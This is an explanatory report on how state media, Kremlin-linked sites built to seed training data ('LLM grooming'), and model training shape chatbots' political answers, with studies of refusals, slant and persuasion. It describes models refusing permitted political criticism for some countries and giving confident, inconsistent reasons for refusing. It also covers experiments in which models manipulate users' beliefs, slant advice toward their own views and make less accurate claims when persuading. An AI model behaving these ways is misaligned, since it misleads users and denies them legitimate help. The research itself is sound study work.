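Waight and colleagues ran six studies to test whether such text changes chatbots' answers. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for long stretches of the same wording in about 189 million Chinese-language pages from CulturaX, an open collection of training text. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions,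 the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. A similar search for text from Chinese Wikipedia found a twelfth as many matches.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so most of the state's wording was in copies on other sites. A company that blocked official Chinese websites would still collect most of it. But CulturaX is an open collection, and outsiders don't know how closely it resembles the data used to train ChatGPT or Claude.

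The second study tested whether five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorized the same kind of text. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, but a model can reproduce a phrase without favoring the view behind it in its other answers.

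To test for an effect on opinions, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original training included little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on general Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, the retrained version answered that China "is a democratic country", while the version trained on general web pages still described it as autocratic.

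All three kinds of text moved answers in Beijing's favour, but scripted news moved them most, so Chinese text in general can't account for the whole effect. The effect also spread to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. The experiment probably overstates the effect on a commercial model, because the state's articles came last in the training and models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last. In a commercial model's training, such articles would be scattered among vast amounts of other text.

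The fourth study returned to commercial models and asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing each one's original language. For questions about China, the assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions unrelated to China. With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

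A more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate. People may also write more warmly about their own country without state pressure, and a model could learn that warmth from their writing. The sixth study, which helps test this explanation, covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. Where it was freest, as in Norway and Denmark, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly harsher. If ordinary national pride were the cause, the answers in the national language should have been more favourable there too.

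This is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation by asking the models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern did not appear, so models don't simply give more favorable answers about every government in these languages.

The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, has since repeated several of them with newer models. Across 38 countries, answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse match). Every newer model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models had memorised more of the state's phrases. Waight and colleagues disclose that Messing accepted a job at Google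 DeepMind after Nature had accepted the paper, and that several of them have received money or work from technology companies. These ties give them no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in those companies' products.

State media has a much weaker effect than direct control of the company. When Waight and colleagues compared answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions.

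### Languages with little other text

Li and colleagues built a dataset of 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. It shows how much of the web text in each language comes from state media. Some outlets have no label for government control, so the figures in the last column are minimums.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
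| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share of state media pages does not necessarily indicate propaganda. In Māori and in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all of these pages came from independent public broadcasters, which may be among the better sources available to a model in those languages.

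The Uyghur figure is high partly because the collection holds only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, of which roughly 30,000 come from state media. The same number would be a negligible share of the more than 600 million Chinese pages. A government can therefore produce a large share of the text in a small language by publishing relatively little, and a model may have few other Uyghur pages to learn from. Nobody has yet shown how much this changes answers in Uyghur, and a model could also draw on what it learned in other languages.

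The low Chinese figure can be consistent with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. The table's figures may therefore understate how far a state's wording has spread, in other languages as well as Chinese.

### When a chatbot searches state media

Li and colleagues also tested how a model answers when it is given state media articles retrieved for the question. They asked 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine, each in the languages of the countries involved. In one version, a question in Russian came with articles only from Russian outlets. In another, the model received articles from all the countries that claimed the territory.

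When a model was given articles from one country, its answers moved toward that country's claim. They moved most when the articles were in English, and so probably meant for foreigners. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the English articles are more partisan or models are more easily persuaded in English. Giving a model articles from every claimant made its answers more consistent across languages.

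State media also made the answers less accurate by the study's measure, agreement with Wikipedia. It lowered agreement in eight of 16 comparisons and raised it in two. Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight comparisons, which is to be expected because Wikipedia was also the answer key. Many territorial disputes also have no settled answer against which to measure accuracy. The four models dated from 2024, and the experiment gave them only state media, whereas a real search would usually return a mixture of sources. The results are most relevant to searches where one government supplies nearly all the coverage.

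### Russian websites with few human readers

Outlets controlled by Russia have published far more in English than those controlled by Ukraine. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from the Russian side with 4,066 from the Ukrainian side. Of the 1,476 topics they identified, over 1,100 contained facts from Russian outlets only. The Russian outlets have human readers abroad, so their output doesn't show that Russia intended to influence chatbots.

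The Pravda network is better evidence of intent. This group of pro-Kremlin websites has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI systems, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, adds that the English site has a directory that makes its pages easy for crawlers to collect.

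This evidence is circumstantial. A contractor paid per article might also fill websites that nobody reads, and many ordinary sites provide such directories. But given the low readership and enormous output, chatbots and search engines are the most likely targets.

The network's aim is clearer than its effect on training data. DFRLab found 37 of its English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, but each monthly release of the archive contains roughly two billion items. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from the pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data only up to December 2023.

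Tests of older propaganda gave mixed results. When the researchers entered the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. DFRLab found no article text in several archived pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, because the websites load their articles in a way the crawler can't read. But the archive did contain readable press releases from Glassbridge sites, and the model reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word. Given these mixed results, DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers is too confident.

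### Why tests of Russian influence disagree

Most of the dispute concerns answers that chatbots give after searching the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, started the dispute in March 2025 by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network. It reported that 33% of the answers repeated the stories. A later study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal sent 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern to four chatbots. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

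In 2026, Demos, a British think tank, studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

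Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found much the same with sanctioned state media in September. A citation alone doesn't show that the chatbot endorsed the claim, since it may have cited the outlet to rebut it.

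*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) reported the highest figures. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search finds mainly the sites that made the claim. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reported low figures from the largest test, which collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models.

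| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Harvard journal, 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked stories | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | About 17%, plus 31% that used them without naming their origin |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |
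| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Under 10%, even on the propaganda themes |

Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier tests exaggerated the problem because they asked too few questions and chose them in ways readers could not check. This is a fair criticism of NewsGuard's 33%, but the number of questions doesn't fully explain why results differ. GDI deliberately looked for subjects on which Russian sites face no competition, and it counted contested claims as well as false ones. The two results are compatible because a chatbot can answer most questions about the war well and still repeat an invented story about a small town that no reliable newspaper has covered.

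Greene and Shapiro also found that when models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. The best model depended on the measure. Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

### Requests to criticise governments

States may also influence what a chatbot refuses to write. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, tested this in March 2026 and published the results in July as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The study covers ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States)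 have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

For each place, the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, posed three yes-or-no questions about whether the target had done a good job and deserved support or protest, and made two requests involving violence. It repeated every prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers. The researchers wrote in English from Australia, used the models' APIs and turned off the hosting companies' extra safety filters, so the results reflect the underlying models more than any consumer app.

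On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive states and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal, because the user had asked for criticism. The rates differed widely between models, and the Board's text gives both rates for eight of them.

| Model | Refused, permissive states | Refused, restrictive states |
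|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, which resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models are most cautious about helping people organise. American models in that study also refused more often when a request was set in China, which is similar to the Board's result.

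The gap was limited to some kinds of request. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of states, and refused more than 90% of requests involving violence for both. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The models' reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, which suggests that the answers had more to do with danger to the protester than with support for the government. However, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions on China favoured the authorities.

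### The reasons models gave for refusing

Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro replied to a request for a flyer about Thailand's king that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. DeepSeek-V3 replied that a flyer against the Saudi government could break Saudi law and endanger people. Claude Opus 4 replied that a flyer about China's government might inflame tensions or be outside its "appropriate role".

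In other refusals, the models cited rules that they did not apply to every leader. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's President Erdogan, and at times said it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about Xi Jinping, telling the user that it did not criticise world leaders, but it also wrote every flyer about Trump and Charles.

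Such explanations are not evidence of why a model refused. A model generates its stated reason as it does the rest of its answer, by producing words that fit, and it has no record of why its training made a refusal likely. A model trained on text about lèse-majesté trials can cite the law even if the law had nothing to do with its refusal. The Board treats the explanations only as clues and warns that their confident tone may mislead users.

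The refusals could have several other causes. The training text may associate criticism of the Thai king with prison. Safety training may have taught a model to avoid requests that could endanger someone, or a company may have restricted certain subjects on purpose. Differences between models suggest that web text is not the only cause. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests, while its Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive states. The two models probably learned from similar text, so post-training is a more likely source of that difference.

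The refusals may also have an innocent explanation. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country and didn't say that the user was in Australia, so the models may reasonably have treated the user as someone in Bangkok who could be arrested for handing out the flyer. The Board could test this by adding a sentence that places the user in Brisbane. If the refusals then stopped, their purpose was to protect the user, whereas continued refusals would greatly strengthen the Board's concern that foreign speech laws now reach people in free countries.

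Taiwan's results also cast doubt on the effect of the laws. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive states. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive states. Taiwan's own laws can't explain that difference, but the models may have been avoiding a sensitive dispute with China. The Claude results are safer to use because the Board's Taiwan figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models contradict its text, apparently because some rows carry the wrong model's name.

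### A small test with money from Meta

The comparison of 14% with 34% rests on only two prompts. Repeating them thousands of times makes the result for those prompts more reliable, but can't show what would happen with an essay, a speech or a differently worded flyer. The Board also picked ten jurisdictions from the extremes, so its averages don't represent the world as a whole. Its statistical model puts the odds of refusal for restrictive states at 8.6 times those for permissive ones, with a margin of error from 2.75 to 27. It is therefore fairly certain that refusal is more likely for restrictive states, but uncertain how much more likely. The Board says the test is deliberately limited and does not claim to settle how any particular model behaves.

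Meta pays for the Board through a trust it can't revoke and doesn't control, and one of the ten models, Llama 4 Maverick, is Meta's. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and it commissioned an outside review from the consultancy Duco Advisors. The results don't suggest favouritism, since Llama's refusal rate rose from zero for permissive states to 30% for restrictive ones, while two competitors' models refused nothing. Still, the Board chose the prompts and models, so it would be useful for a group with no funding from AI companies to repeat the study.

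### Did a state seek this influence?

The Pravda network is the only one of these cases with good evidence that someone set out to influence chatbots. China's government was scripting news articles to control its newspapers long before ChatGPT existed, and Waight and colleagues describe the influence on chatbots so far as "indirect and unintentional". Thailand and Saudi Arabia wrote their speech laws to silence people, and the Board does not report that either government asked an AI company for anything.

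Governments can now read the same research and act on it. Waight and colleagues fear that they will publish more free text to change models' answers. Outsiders could look for signs of this, such as a state outlet that starts publishing heavily in a language with few readers, or one that redesigns its site for crawlers while its human audience stays small.

Direct government requests to companies would be harder to see. The Board's main recommendation is that AI companies disclose government requests that affect a model at any stage from training to daily use, and publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. Google, Meta and X already publish some information about governments' requests to remove content. The Board also wants companies to check whether their training data or safety training has accidentally introduced speech restrictions into a model, and to warn the businesses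 that build products on it.

The Board also says that users should be told when a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer, and which country was responsible, but this proposal is harder to carry out. A company can notify users if it added a rule at a government's request, but not if the model became cautious about Thailand's king through training and nobody at the company knows. Asking the model to explain itself would produce another unreliable reason.

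## Tests of political slant and of its effect on users

Tests of the same chatbot's politics can give very different results. In June 2026 the Washington Post found that 40% of Grok's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. In October, researchers made a newer version of Grok choose between the two main parties' midterm candidates, and it picked the Republican 92% of the time. Both results can be right, because the testers asked for different things and scored the replies differently.

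### Ways to measure slant

The simplest method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass, for example, places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Anyone can easily repeat such a test on a new model, and Brookings did so to show that Grok had moved right since 2024. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test closer to a real campaign, with statements taken from quizzes that match Danish voters with candidates.

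A questionnaire score depends heavily on the conditions of the test. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass test in the role of 200,000 invented people. Even with no political label in the descriptions of these people, the smaller models' answers covered 14% to 35% of the compass, and the largest models' covered up to 49%. Fixed choices also hide the reasons for an answer. A model that opposes tariffs because they hurt the poor gets the same score as one that opposes them on free-market grounds.

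Researchers can instead make matching requests from opposite sides, such as one essay for stricter gun laws and another for looser ones, and compare the replies. The Oversight Board's protest flyers were a variation on this method. Pairs show whether a model refuses one side or gives it weaker help, which a single conversation can't show. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* used pairs to look for rhetoric that favours one side while sounding neutral. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup*, none of the leading models tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and Claude, scored well on both of the benchmark's measures. The method doesn't test accuracy, since two essays can be equally good and equally false. It also tests how a model writes on request, which may differ from how it gives advice.

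A forced choice can expose a lean that a polite answer conceals. In an MIT study of 16 million answers about the 2024 US election, models would not predict the winner, so the researchers asked about exit polls and worked out which candidate's voters each model treated as more typical of the whole electorate, Fortune (2025) reported. But a forced choice shows only the direction of a lean, not its strength. A model that very slightly preferred the Democrat in every race would score the same as one that strongly did.

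The other main method is to ask people whether they see a slant in the answers. In the Stanford study of 24 models, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, adds that many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, and that more users trusted the result. But raters from both parties may miss the same omission, and they may mark an accurate answer as slanted because it contradicts something they believe.

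Human raters are expensive, so many researchers now use AI models as judges. The evaluation company Vetto, which uses a panel of four models, warns that the political biases of both human and AI judges may affect the scores. Using models from different companies is a sensible precaution, but their scores could still agree because the models share a political slant.

### The same question in different words

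In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy, in several wordings. The table gives the approximate wordings for a question about cancelling student debt, with the results on the policy questions for one open-weight model, Muse Glimmer 30B.

| Wording | What the reply reveals | Muse on policy questions |
|---|---|---|
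| "You must choose: should governments cancel student debt or not?" | Which side the model picks when it can't decline | Took a strong position on 73% of questions |
| "Give me the best argument for cancelling it" | Whether it will argue for a side on request | Argued either side at close to full strength |
| "I lean toward cancelling it. Help me think it through" | Whether its own position affects its help | Reached no verdict in about 88% of replies |

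The same model would seem highly opinionated to a tester who forced it to choose and neutral to one who asked it for help with the decision.

Using both wordings is more informative than using either alone. When asked for help, Claude Sonnet 5 also reached no verdict in about 88% of its replies, so users would have seen little difference between it and Muse. When forced to choose, Sonnet took a strong position on only 4% of the policy questions, whereas Muse took firm positions that it had not stated when asked for help.

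### The midterm test: one name, no hedging

The most widely reported forced-choice test of 2026 came from Convovo, a research team working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. On 21 October the team asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes the method from Convovo's published code and data. In its prompt, the team named the race but not the candidates, and told the model to give a single name and not to hedge. The team used the companies' APIs with web search on, and asked about each race three times.

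| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The published percentages, 97% Democratic for GPT and 92% Republican for Grok, count only answers that chose one of the two main parties. Across all answers, GPT chose the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok the Republican 66%. The lean is still large, and the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

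Grok and GPT also used different sources. Begeek reports that Grok used a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, X in 41% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, along with nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok tended to search for their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes researched only the Democrat. Grok compared both candidates more often, and was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a serious controversy.

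The team then switched off web search. In a trial of 30 races, GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three races. A larger run covered all 479 races and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of those races, and GPT did so in 43.

Parikh concludes that GPT's decision is already largely in its weights, while Grok's depends on its searches and sources. The evidence for GPT is good, since its lean persisted without the web. The evidence for Grok is less clear, because its refusals show that it needed the web to answer at all but not which way it leans, and three Democratic picks are too few to establish a lean. Grok also chose its own search terms and which pages to rely on, so its training could have influenced the result through the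 search.

Grok doesn't always draw on conservative sites, either. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok drew especially often on the New York Times. The results may differ because Convovo demanded a recommendation, and voter guides from campaign groups tell people whom to choose, which newspaper reports generally don't.

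Convovo also found about 1,240 extra tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in every request to Grok. The team had not added a system prompt and could not read or remove the extra text. It was long enough to hold several paragraphs of political guidance, but it could also have been ordinary directions for using a search tool, and only xAI can say which.

### Did ChatGPT's users see this?

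OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default in political conversations, and that a test through the API does not reflect what users normally experience. Both companies' consumer apps refused Convovo's question, which supports the second claim.

Better support comes from tests on people's own ChatGPT accounts. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last four days before the midterms. Each user asked ChatGPT the same election questions twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies, which were not told which replies were personalised, scored the replies from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They identified an outright recommendation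 in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

Memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is far too small to notice in any one reply. The change came from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone stayed much the same. These figures are preliminary. Because the study compared personalised answers with ordinary ones, it could not detect a lean that ChatGPT shows to everybody.

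OpenAI is therefore right that its app rarely tells people to vote for Democrats, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT is objective. Convovo's result still matters to people who use other companies' products built on the API, because those products may lack the app's safeguards. The preference in the weights could also affect which facts ChatGPT selects when it describes two candidates without naming a favourite.

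### The Post's test and its thirty-word answers

The Post asked the models policy questions, which is closer to ordinary use than demanding that they name a candidate. Westwood's Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth and researchers at Stanford had designed the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. Schaul queried the models through APIs without personalisation and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took an exclusively right-leaning position only once. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek leaned furthest left, according to The Decoder.

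The 30-word limit left little room for a second point of view, so it may have made some models look more one-sided than they would in a normal reply. But it can't explain the whole result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. Mentioning both sides is also a fairly low standard, since an answer could give one argument from each and still make the weaker case sound ridiculous.

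The newspaper disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. The partnership is less worrying because OpenAI's model did worst in the test. Digital Trends points out that the test covered short answers to political questions and did not examine anyone's vote.

Some evaluations get alarming figures by counting slant together with other faults. According to Bloomberg Government, Forum AI's study of four chatbots reported that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". The 90% isn't a rate of political bias, since an answer with no slant would count as a failure if it relied on a poor source.

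### When developers test themselves

OpenAI published its own method in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checked the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

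OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all replies, and most people use ChatGPT for things like homework, recipes and code, so even a chatbot that slanted every political answer would have a low rate. The share of political replies with a slant would have been more useful.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of matching requests, one from the left and one from the right, on 150 topics, and used a Claude model to judge whether each model's answers treated both sides alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

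Both companies have a conflict of interest, because they sell the models they graded and decided what would count as bias. Anthropic scored two competitors above its own models and released its prompts and grading instructions, so crude favouritism is unlikely. A subtler problem is that a company naturally trains its models toward its own definition of fairness. Claude may do well on paired requests partly because Anthropic trained it to treat them alike, which would not guarantee fairness in other situations, such as giving advice.

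Groups that test other companies' products can have conflicts of interest too. Pradhan and colleagues work for Amazon, which sells AI models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Vetto sells evaluations. Their methods still deserve attention, but readers should want someone else to replicate the results.

### Why results for one model disagree

| Test | What the model had to do | Grok | OpenAI's model | Gemini |
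|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Help both sides equally | 96% even-handed | 89% even-handed | 97% even-handed |
| The Post, June 2026 | Answer a policy question in 30 words | 40% only left-leaning | 80% only left-leaning | Over 90% gave both sides |
| Vetto | Stay neutral through a long argument | Passed 72% of runs | Passed 34% | Passed 30% |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Name one candidate after a web search | 92% Republican | 97% Democratic | Not tested |

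Gemini came first in the Post's test and last of five models in Vetto's. Vetto used conversations of 26 to 30 messages, in which another model played the user and tried to get the chatbot to take sides. A model can present both sides in its first reply and then give in to a persistent user ten messages later. Grok 4.3 resisted this pressure better than the others, though the same version often gave one-sided answers to the Post's short questions.

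Grok's switch from left-leaning arguments to Republican candidates has several possible causes. The Post tested Grok 4.3 and Convovo tested Grok 4.7, and xAI may have changed its training in between. Convovo also allowed web searches, and its requests carried the unexplained extra text. Choosing a candidate is also a different task from answering a question about policy. Because the tests differed in several ways at once, comparing their results can't establish which difference mattered.

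A researcher could separate them by giving both versions both sets of questions, with and without search. Until someone does that, "Grok leans right" and "Grok leans left" are both incomplete descriptions. A result is useful when the tester reports the version, the wording of the questions, whether the model could search, and how they counted refusals.

### Do slanted answers change people's minds?

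In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's political bias affects users' opinions and decisions. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and assigned each to a chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no added bias. In one task, participants gave their opinions on political topics that few people know well, discussed the topics with the chatbot and then answered again. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise the budget after talking to the chatbot.

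People who used a biased chatbot tended to move toward its side in both tasks, even when its politics were the opposite of their own. Those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak. The obscure topics probably made people easier to influence, since people are less likely to have a firm opinion on something like a zoning rule. The study measured opinions straight after the conversation, so it can't show how long the changes lasted.

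Larger experiments have measured how much chatbots can change people's views when they try to. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same kind of model. A chatbot that combined the most effective techniques shifted people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with participants from part of the study a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

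The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions in the prompt by up to 27%. The methods that worked best also tended to make the claims less accurate. An owner who wanted to influence opinion would therefore do better with calm replies full of statistics, some of them wrong, than with fiery rhetoric, and the calm replies would also look more objective.

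Changing a preference between candidates is harder, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), 2,306 Americans talked before the 2024 election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters about 10 points. The effects were presumably smaller in the United States because voters there had already heard nearly everything about Trump.

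In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate manipulation by a language model in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. When told to manipulate, the model could change both beliefs and behaviour. But using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make it more effective, so counting loaded phrases in a chatbot's replies is a poor way to estimate its influence.

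These experiments show what is possible under favourable conditions. Researchers paid participants to discuss politics with a chatbot and, in most cases, told the chatbot to change their minds. A person who asks one question about tariffs gives a chatbot much less opportunity to persuade. Pradhan and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that an ordinary conversation, where nobody has told the model to persuade, can have an effect too small to detect.

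### Labels and warnings

Telling people that a message was written by AI does little to stop it from persuading them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by an AI model. They told some participants that the author was an AI, some that it was a human expert, and others nothing. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that, though most people believed them.

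Such a label does not warn of a slant, and a reader might reasonably think that an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. More specific warnings have had mixed results. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which people learned that a system was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with its users. The warning changed what people thought of the system but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

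This casts doubt on the disclosure rules that American regulators prefer. People may read and believe a notice saying only that a chatbot has "conservative principles" and still be influenced by the chatbot's claims.

### Advice that leans toward the model's own side

Most of the persuasion experiments assigned the chatbot a side to argue. In November 2026, Pradhan and colleagues reported that models also favour their own positions without being told to. They first established each model's position on a question by forcing it to choose a side six times. Then they asked it for help with the same question, once as a user leaning toward its position and once as a user leaning away from it. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores meaning support for the model's own choice.

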